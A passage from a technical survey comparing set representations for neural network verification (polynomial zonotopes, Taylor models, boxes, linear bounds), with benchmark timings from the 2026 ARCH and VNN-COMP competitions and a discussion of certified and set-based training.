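Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant, so they need no conversion. The next two tables give the seconds that each tool took to verify a property. The first is for ReLU controllers:

| Benchmark | State variables | Sherlock | JuliaReach | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 30 | 2,040 | 13 |
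| Cruise control | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 526 | 93 | 3 |
| Airplane | 12 | failed | 29 | 7 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second compares polynomial zonotopes with two Taylor-model tools on sigmoid and tanh controllers. B1 to B5 are small systems with two or three state variables, and a dash means there is no usable figure.

| Benchmark | Sigmoid: Verisig 2.0 | Sigmoid: POLAR | Sigmoid: polynomial zonotopes | Tanh: Verisig 2.0 | Tanh: POLAR | Tanh: polynomial zonotopes |
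|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 49 | 23 | 2 | 48 | 25 | 8 |
| B2 | 8 | 10 | 1 | failed | 3 | failed |
| B3 | 47 | 37 | 3 | 43 | 38 | 3 |
| B4 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| B5 | 1,063 | 25 | 2 | 168 | 31 | 2 |
| TORA | 83 | – | 1 | 70 | – | 1 |
| Cruise control | – | – | – | 1,512 | 312 | 2 |

Polynomial zonotopes, Verisig and ReachNN* all failed on B2 with the tanh controller, and only POLAR succeeded. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the slower times of Verisig 2.0 and POLAR to the growth of the Taylor remainder.

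Only the times for polynomial zonotopes are new measurements. Kochdumper and colleagues took the others from three earlier papers, by the developers of JuliaReach, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR. They did this so that each tool's settings would be tuned by its own developers, but the Sherlock times come from the JuliaReach paper. The times also come from different machines. A faster processor could easily account for the difference between 1 and 2 seconds, but not for a ratio of 150 on cruise control.

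Later results show that software can account for much of such a gap. In the 2021 figures, JuliaReach took 31 times as long as polynomial zonotopes on the unicycle and 157 times as long on TORA with ReLU. When both ran on the same server in 2026, JuliaReach used the same shapes as before but was slightly faster on the unicycle and took only 7 times as long on TORA.

### The 2026 competition

The 2026 ARCH competition is the fairest comparison so far. Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on the same 64-core server, on 12 benchmarks with up to 12 state variables. CORA, the tool of Kochdumper and colleagues, used polynomial zonotopes throughout. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both used Taylor models for the plant, but for the network CROWN-Reach used linear bounds and JuliaReach used zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, used boxes or polytopes.

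The table gives results for the first three tools on benchmarks where their results differ. A time means that the tool proved the property, and "pieces" is the number of parts into which it split the initial set.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 s | 2.9 s, 12 pieces | 66 s, 240 pieces |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.15 s |
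| TORA, tanh controller | 2.4 s | 5.9 s | 0.12 s |
| Unicycle | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s, 21 pieces |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 s, 225 pieces | 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

The quadrotor is the best case for polynomial zonotopes. Six of its 12 state variables, the positions and velocities, can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, over a horizon of 5 seconds. CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long as CORA, even though it worked on its pieces in parallel. JuliaReach could prove the property only when the six variables started between −0.004 and 0.004, a hundredth of the required width.

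The double pendulum gives the opposite result. Each of its four state variables starts between 1 and 1.3, and all must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved this by splitting, whereas CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. CORA can also split, and it used far less time than the other two, so its result doesn't show that polynomial zonotopes are unsuitable.

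On TORA, JuliaReach's performance varied greatly with the activation function. With the sigmoid and tanh controllers, it needed no splitting and was 20 to 30 times as fast as CORA. With the ReLU controller, its zonotopes were again too loose, and it took seven times as long as CORA. The ReLU case also has a different property, which covers 20 seconds instead of 5, so the activation function may not be the only reason for the difference.

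Nobody has solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft approaches another and its speed must never exceed 0.2 plus about 0.002 times the distance between them. Computing the distance requires a square root, so the condition is nonlinear, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this. But the initial set also leaves almost no margin, because the speed limit at its nearest corner is 0.403 and the fastest initial speed is 0.396. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities, which lowers the fastest initial speed to 0.198.

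CORA's enclosure of the docking spacecraft also grew extremely large over the 40 control cycles, though simulated runs looked stable. Because the plant is linear, most of this growth probably comes from the network, which has two layers of 256 tanh neurons.

Another hard case is CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof over 10 seconds takes 500 passes through the network. CORA was the only tool to prove the property, and it did so only for an initial set 40% as wide as required in each dimension, which is less than 3% of the required volume. The proof took 227 seconds.

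The remaining benchmarks are less useful for comparing the shapes. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the single pendulum's property in under 5 seconds and a rotating rigid body's in under 8. They also showed that the airplane and the double pendulum's other controller violate their properties, but one violating trajectory is enough to show that.

In an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, the original property covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the three tools checked a simpler version with the choice fixed in advance. With the middle acceleration, all three found two of the four starting climb rates safe and two unsafe. CORA and CROWN-Reach also checked the worst acceleration and found only one climb rate safe. The twelfth benchmark, a navigation task, compares two ways of training the controller.

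### What else affects the times

In several rows of the table, how the initial set is split matters as much as the shape. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set along only four of its six uncertain variables, into 8, 8, 8 and 2 parts, which makes 1,024 pieces. Eight parts along all six would have made 262,144. A developer who splits well can make a loose shape look much better than a less expert user could.

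The developers also tuned other settings separately for each benchmark. JuliaReach, for instance, used Taylor expansions of degree 3 in time for some problems and degree 5 for others, with error tolerances between 10⁻⁹ and 0.5. The times do not include the work of finding these settings.

The tools also use different programming languages. CORA runs in MATLAB, JuliaReach in Julia, and immrax in JAX, a Python library that compiles the computation before running it. Sasaki and colleagues warn readers to allow for these differences.

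We can estimate how much the implementation affects speed from JuliaReach's progress between the 2025 and 2026 competitions. Its developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries, while the benchmarks and the server stayed the same. The time for TORA with ReLU fell from 232 to 66 seconds, and the time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. The unicycle and the single pendulum also ran two to three times as fast. So a threefold difference between two tools is weak evidence about their shapes, though the hundredfold difference on the quadrotor is much stronger evidence.

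All of these controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and no more than a thousand neurons. The results may not carry over to larger controllers, such as those that process images.

### Polytopes that turn with the system

immrax can enclose the loop in a polytope whose sides turn as the system moves. The method comes from Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*. It simulates one trajectory m from the middle of the initial set and describes each side of the polytope by a direction c and an offset d:

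c·(x − m) ≤ d

Suppose first that the system is linear, so that x changes at the rate Ax and the difference x − m changes at the rate A(x − m). If c changes at the rate −cA, the two changes cancel and c·(x − m) stays constant along every trajectory, so the offset never has to grow and the polytope is exact. Changing c in this way is the continuous-time version of multiplying a direction by the inverse of a layer's weight matrix.

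The four directions turn with the steadily turning square, so after a quarter turn the enclosure is exactly the original square. A box with fixed directions was 4.8 times as wide.

If the system is nonlinear and x changes at the rate f(x), the method replaces A with the matrix J of partial derivatives of f at m. The cancellation is then incomplete, and what remains is

c·(f(x) − f(m) − J(x − m))

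The offset must grow at least as fast as the largest value of this expression on that side of the polytope. immrax bounds that value with interval arithmetic. The linear part has cancelled, so for a smooth system the expression shrinks to about a quarter when the set's width halves.

Harapanahalli and Coogan prove that, under mild regularity conditions, the directions can change in any continuous way as long as the offsets compensate. Fixing the directions along the coordinate axes gives the boxes that immrax originally used. The enclosure can also have curved sides. Computing an ellipsoid around the states of a robot arm took 18.6 seconds, because the method had to solve an optimisation problem at each of 1,000 time steps.

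Polytopes were much faster in their test on the Van der Pol oscillator, which has no neural network. The initial set was 0.25 wide and 0.0025 high. immrax followed this set for one full cycle in 0.008 seconds, after compilation. The polytope then passed entirely through the initial set, which confirmed that the cycle is stable. The theorem assumes an exact solution for m, c and d, but the experiment used an ordinary numerical solver with no reported error bound.

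For the competition, immrax encloses the network between parallel linear functions and includes it in the linearisation. It used polytopes to prove the TORA properties for the sigmoid and tanh controllers in 0.04 seconds each. Boxes were enough for cruise control, and the proof took 0.12 seconds.

These times are not directly comparable with those of the other tools, because immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of holding it between readings. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and changes at the rate u, with u = −x. If the controller holds each command for one unit of time, x is exactly 0 at the end of the first period. With continuous feedback, x can still be as large as 0.37 at that time, so the claim that x is below 0.1 is true only when the command is held.

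Conversely, with u = −3x, continuous feedback makes x shrink, but holding each command for one unit of time turns x into −2x at every step, so x grows in magnitude without limit. A proof for continuous feedback therefore doesn't carry over to a digital controller without a further argument.

In the competition, this changed the answer for the single pendulum. The other three tools proved that the controller meets the requirement, while immrax found a trajectory that violates it under continuous feedback. For the rotating rigid body, immrax's results table in the competition report marks the property as violated, but the text describes it as verified.

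## When does a looser shape win?

A verifier can prove more with a looser shape than with a tighter one if the looser shape is fast enough to compute on many small pieces of the input set. The looser shape can also work better if training has given the network weights that suit it.

### What each shape costs

The first table shows how much computation is needed to move each shape through one hidden layer of n neurons. The network has d inputs, and the set has already passed through m hidden layers. The set has q generators, and e equations if it is a constrained zonotope. A Taylor model of degree k has up to T = C(d + k, k) terms per neuron.

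| Shape | Multiplications for the weight matrix | Work for the activations | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2n² | two function values per neuron | 2n |
| Zonotope | n²(q + 1) | n(q + 1) multiplications | n(q + 1) |
| Linear bounds (CROWN, DeepPoly) | 2n²(d + (m − 1)n) | little | 2n times the larger of n and d |
| Constrained zonotope | n²(q + 1) | 2n linear programs | (n + e)(q + 1) |
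| Taylor model, degree k | n²(T + 1) | up to (k − 1)nT² multiplications | n(T + 1) |
| Polynomial zonotope, degree k | n²(q + 1) | up to about nqᵏ multiplications | n(q + 1), plus the exponents |

The second table shows the formulas applied to the last hidden layer of two networks, assuming that every earlier neuron is unstable. The small network is an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The large one is an image classifier with 784 inputs and seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The polynomial zonotope uses quadratics in the first two layers of the small network and the first layer of the large one, and lines in the other layers, without order reduction.

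| Shape | ACAS Xu: multiplications | ACAS Xu: numbers stored | Image network: multiplications | Image network: numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 5,000 | 100 | 125,000 | 500 |
| Zonotope | 640,000 | 12,800 | 143 million | 571,000 |
| Linear bounds | 1.0 million | 5,000 | 254 million | 392,000 |
| Constrained zonotope | 2.5 million, plus 100 linear programs | 805,000 | 424 million, plus 500 linear programs | 32 million |
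| Taylor model, degree 2 | 55,000 | 1,100 | 19 billion | 77 million |
| Polynomial zonotope | 6.6 million | 133,000 | 19 billion | 78 million |

With five inputs, the Taylor model takes less work than the zonotope because it has only 21 terms per neuron and puts all its errors in a box. With 784 inputs, it takes 135 times as much work as the zonotope. A second quadratic layer in the image network would give the polynomial zonotope about 16 billion generators, so at this size a verifier has to reduce the set or use only lines.

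### How fast splitting tightens the bounds

When a verifier halves the width of the input set, a box's excess also roughly halves. For a smooth network, a zonotope's excess falls to about a quarter, because the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the width. For example, the best line with the chord's slope approximates a sigmoid on [0, 2] with an error of ±0.020. With a separate line for each half, the error is ±0.004 on [0, 1] and ±0.006 on [1, 2].

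Suppose both shapes start with the same excess and a proof requires it to be 100 times smaller. Boxes then need pieces one-hundredth as wide along every input, while zonotopes need pieces only one-tenth as wide. With five inputs, that means ten billion boxes or 100,000 zonotopes. One zonotope takes 128 times as much work as a box on the ACAS Xu network, so the zonotopes still take far less work in total.

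If the excess only has to fall to a quarter of its initial size, boxes take less work by this calculation. With five inputs, 1,024 boxes are needed, compared with 32 zonotopes, but the boxes take a quarter as much work in total. In practice, boxes usually start with more excess than zonotopes, which reduces this advantage.

ReLU networks behave differently because a zonotope is exact on any piece where no neuron is unstable. If we cut the input square of the small two-neuron network into 100 squares with sides of 0.2, ten of them lie along the edge x₁ = 1, where y₁ reaches its maximum of 2. Boxes give a bound of 2.2 on all ten. Zonotopes give exactly 2 on eight of them and 2.1 on the two at the corners, where one neuron is still unstable. A verifier using zonotopes therefore needs to cut only the two corner squares again to improve the bound.

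The number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input once gives 32 pieces for a five-input ACAS Xu network but about 10²³⁶ for an image with 784 independent pixels. The hardness results of Froese and colleagues imply that, under standard assumptions, no exact method avoids such growth in general.

Whether a verifier can cut the input set depends on how many inputs can vary, not on the size of the network. One benchmark in the 2026 competition joins a network that generates camera images to one that estimates distances from them. The largest version has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can still cut its input set.

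### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, the method behind ReachLipBnB, splits only those parts of the input set whose bounds do not yet prove the desired property.

For ReLU networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on a neuron instead of a network input. They cut where the neuron's input t changes sign, as the exact methods do, which makes the neuron stable in both parts.

In the small network, three parts are enough to prove that y₁ ≤ 2:

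1. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second neuron outputs 0. The upper line for the first neuron gives y₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 ≤ 2.
2. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then y₁ = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2.
3. If both are at least 0, then y₁ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Cutting the input square into smaller boxes never gives exactly 2, because the piece at the corner (1, 1) always contains inputs on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂.

Most proofs also have to use the conditions that define each part. Solving a linear program would do this, but using multipliers takes less computation. Where t ≥ 0, adding a nonnegative multiple of t to a valid upper bound gives another valid upper bound, and some multiples make the final bound tighter. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that leading tools have settled on combining fast linear bounds with such multipliers for the extra constraints.

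A bound that takes c times as much work reduces the total work only if it makes the search tree more than c times smaller. Each level of splitting can double the number of parts, so a zonotope that takes 128 times as much work as a box has to make the tree about seven levels shallower. On the image network, where the factor is 1,142, the tree has to be about ten levels shallower.

Graphics processors strengthen the case for bounds that take little computation and memory, because they can process thousands of parts in one large matrix multiplication, but all the parts have to fit in memory. The machine chosen for most tools in the 2026 competition has a graphics processor with 24 GB. At eight bytes per number, that memory holds about 6 million boxes at the last layer of the image network, or 5,000 zonotopes, but only 39 Taylor models of degree 2. Working memory would lower all three figures.

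### The 2026 verification competition

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportional share, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows nine of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Main method | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with splitting | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
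| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets with splitting | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with splitting | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | logical search combined with enclosures | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
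| nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| Agate | boxes with input splitting | 0 | 254 | – |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors perform best, as they did the year before. The proofs column is a better measure of the shapes than the score, because tools normally find counterexamples by searching for them directly. NNV's count may include results with only probabilistic guarantees, because the tool also has a statistical method.

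CORA trails the top tools partly because it has results on only 13 benchmarks, compared with 24 for PyRAT and α,β-CROWN. It also used ordinary zonotopes here, not the polynomial zonotopes it uses for control loops. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote Vibecheck over two months.

On ACAS Xu, where splitting the five inputs works well, the choice between zonotopes and linear bounds hardly mattered. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 problems, and CORA solved 184. Of the 139 properties that hold, Agate proved 85 with boxes, while SuperSimple, which used much tighter linear bounds but did not split, proved 54. The looser shape did better, although Agate had a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not. Agate scored zero overall because a bug made its counterexamples invalid.

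Boxes did much worse on a benchmark of convolutional networks that predict how long aircraft parts will last. Agate, which uses boxes, proved none of the benchmark's 45 true properties, while eight other tools proved them all. Agate is an early version, so the shape may not be the only reason.

On CIFAR-100 images, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and PyRAT proved 88, while CORA and SuperSimple proved none. But the α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple relies mainly on CROWN and a version of CROWN with optimised slopes, so its result makes splitting look more valuable than it would look on an unfiltered set of images.

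The benchmark with the image network from the cost table has no such filter, and splitting added little there. With an average limit of 30 seconds per problem, the best tools proved 25 of 180 properties, PyRAT proved 24, and SuperSimple and CORA each proved 21. Another 127 properties were false, so the best tools left only 28 undecided.

### Why training favours boxes

Certified training makes a network easier to verify. For each training image, it encloses the network's outputs for all images within ε of it, then adjusts the weights to lower the greatest loss within that enclosure. A loose enclosure overestimates the true worst-case loss, so training may restrict the network more than necessary. One would therefore expect tighter enclosures to produce better networks.

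In certified training, boxes have usually done better than tighter shapes. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) calls this the paradox of certified training, in which networks trained with boxes had higher ordinary and certified accuracy than those trained with DeepPoly's linear bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier can prove that the network gives the correct label under every allowed change to the image.

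Jovanović and colleagues (2022) and Lee and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to optimisation. Training follows the slope of the loss, which works best when a small change in the weights has a small, predictable effect on the loss. With tighter relaxations, the loss can jump, has more sharp corners and is more sensitive to changes in the weights.

DeepPoly's rule for an unstable ReLU can make a bound jump. To minimise the area of the relaxation, it uses the lower line h ≥ 0 if u is smaller than |l|, and h ≥ t if u is larger. If l = −1 and u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower bound on the neuron's output drops from 0 to −1 as u passes 1. With a box, the lower bound stays at 0 and the upper bound rises smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01.

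Gaussian loss smoothing averages the loss over small random changes to the weights. This smooths out such jumps and makes it possible to train with tight relaxations, which is useful because tighter relaxations can represent more functions exactly. The paradox is therefore about which loss is easier to minimise and does not show that boxes give better bounds.

Newer methods still train with boxes but deliberately make them too small, because smaller boxes restrict the network less. The loss then no longer bounds every possible output, but the final guarantee is unaffected because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

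*CTBENCH* (2024) compares such methods using propagation tightness. This is the radius of the tightest box divided by the radius from interval bound propagation, with the network treated as locally linear. For small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had a tightness close to 0, so their boxes were very loose. For large ε, the relationship was less clear. A good network for small ε therefore benefits from some box training but needs a tighter method for its final proof.

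That proof can take a long time. The networks in the table come from a 2026 competition benchmark and were trained on CIFAR-10 with a method based on boxes. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images.

| Largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
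| 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For the smaller change, the wide network classified more images correctly but had a lower certified accuracy. Its extra timeouts, on 7.7% of the images, could explain the whole 5.7-point drop, so it may be just as robust and only harder to verify. Across these networks and two for another dataset, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out, and those timeouts took about 35 days of run time in total.

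The benchmark contains 60 problems from these six networks, chosen to include many slow ones. α,β-CROWN proved 27, PyRAT proved 6 and CORA solved none. So linear bounds did much better than zonotopes on the hard cases, even for networks trained with boxes.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that two early methods, one using only boxes and the other combining them with CROWN, perform much better than earlier publications reported. Progress for larger input changes has stalled. The paper recommends training networks that take little computation to verify instead of using longer time limits to verify a few more images.

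### Training with zonotopes

Set-based training, which Koller, Ladner and Althoff introduced in 2025, propagates a zonotope through the network at every training step. Its loss depends on the whole output set and penalises the set's size, so training favours weights that keep the zonotope small. According to Fingerhut and colleagues, each step takes on the order of q times as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

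*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to train a network that serves as a barrier certificate, which proves that a system is safe. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is positive on all unsafe states, at most 0 on all initial states, and decreasing along the system's motion wherever B = 0. A trajectory that starts in an initial state can therefore never enter the unsafe region.

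The loss measures how far the enclosures are from satisfying these conditions. For the unsafe states, let y be the lower end of the zonotope's output range and ε a small positive number. The loss term is max(0, ε − y), which is 0 only if B is positive on every unsafe state. The other two conditions have similar terms. For the third, the method repeatedly splits the state space and discards pieces where B cannot be 0. Because the enclosures are sound, the proof is complete once the total loss reaches 0. Earlier methods trained on samples and then ran a separate verifier, starting again if it found a counterexample.

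A navigation task in the 2026 ARCH competition shows how much set-based training can help in a control loop. A robot starts in a square with sides of 0.2, has to avoid an obstacle, and must be in a goal region after 6 seconds. Its controller has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and acts every 0.2 seconds, so a proof covers 30 passes. Sasaki and colleagues compare a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with one trained on sets:

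| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no proof | 33 s, 225 pieces |

Set-based training made CORA's proof about 180 times as fast and CROWN-Reach's six times as fast. CORA took three times as long as CROWN-Reach on the standard controller but a tenth as long on the set-trained one. JuliaReach's zonotopes were too loose to prove the property for the standard controller, but JuliaReach proved it for the set-trained one faster than CROWN-Reach did.

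Part of CORA's gain may come from how well its methods match the training, since the same research group developed both. But all four tools benefited, including two that use linear bounds for the network. The task compares only one pair of controllers, and only on how easy they are to verify, not on how well they steer.

### Networks that need no set propagation

The mixed-monotone networks of Fingerhut and colleagues take this idea further, because computing their enclosure takes only two ordinary passes. The size of the enclosure is a simple function of the weights, and training minimises

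squared prediction error + w · (total width of the enclosure)

where the weight w sets how much the width matters. A training step takes three ordinary passes through the network, one for the prediction and two for the enclosure. Set-based training, by contrast, has to carry all the generators of a zonotope.

The next table shows the effect of w for a function of one variable and for the water tanks. Accuracy is R², the share of the variation in the target that the network explains. Width is relative to the range of sampled outputs.

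| w | One variable: accuracy | One variable: width | Tanks: accuracy | Tanks: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.82 | 0.9999 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.02 | 0.9998 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.004 | 0.9985 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 1.00 | 0.865 | 1.00 |

A small penalty removes almost all of the excess width with little or no loss of accuracy. Once the enclosure is tight, a larger penalty can narrow it only by making the function flatter, which reduces accuracy.

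The architecture can also reduce accuracy. Fingerhut and colleagues found that its R² was never more than 0.011 below that of ordinary networks, which they describe as no sacrifice. But the ordinary networks left so little variance unexplained that a small drop in R² can increase it many times over. For the four-layer networks on the function of one variable, R² fell from 0.9998 to 0.9895, so the unexplained share rose roughly 50-fold, from 0.02% to about 1%. It about doubled on the pendulum and hardly changed for the eight-layer networks on the tanks.

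In return, the enclosure is fast to compute. For eight-layer networks with one input, it took 0.21 milliseconds, compared with 54 for CROWN and 4,330 for α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes of its lines. α-CROWN's enclosure was tighter, at 0.2% wider than the sampled range, compared with 5% for the faster one. But in the time α-CROWN took for one enclosure, a verifier could compute the faster one on more than 20,000 pieces of the input set.

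On ordinary networks, the advantage of mixed-monotone enclosures over zonotopes grows with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, the mixed-monotone enclosure was 7% wider than the sampled range and the zonotope was 77% wider. With 100 inputs, the mixed-monotone enclosure was 17% wider, while the zonotope was 360 times as wide as the sampled range. Only two of the inputs affected the target nonlinearly, so a harder function might give different results.

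Zonotopes still give smaller enclosures for small input sets, because their error shrinks faster as the input set shrinks. With four layers, the mixed-monotone enclosure became smaller only when the input could move by about 0.2 in each direction. With eight layers, 0.04 was typically enough, and with two layers the mixed-monotone enclosure was never smaller in the tested range. Fingerhut and colleagues tested only regression problems, so it is unclear how much accuracy an image classifier would lose.
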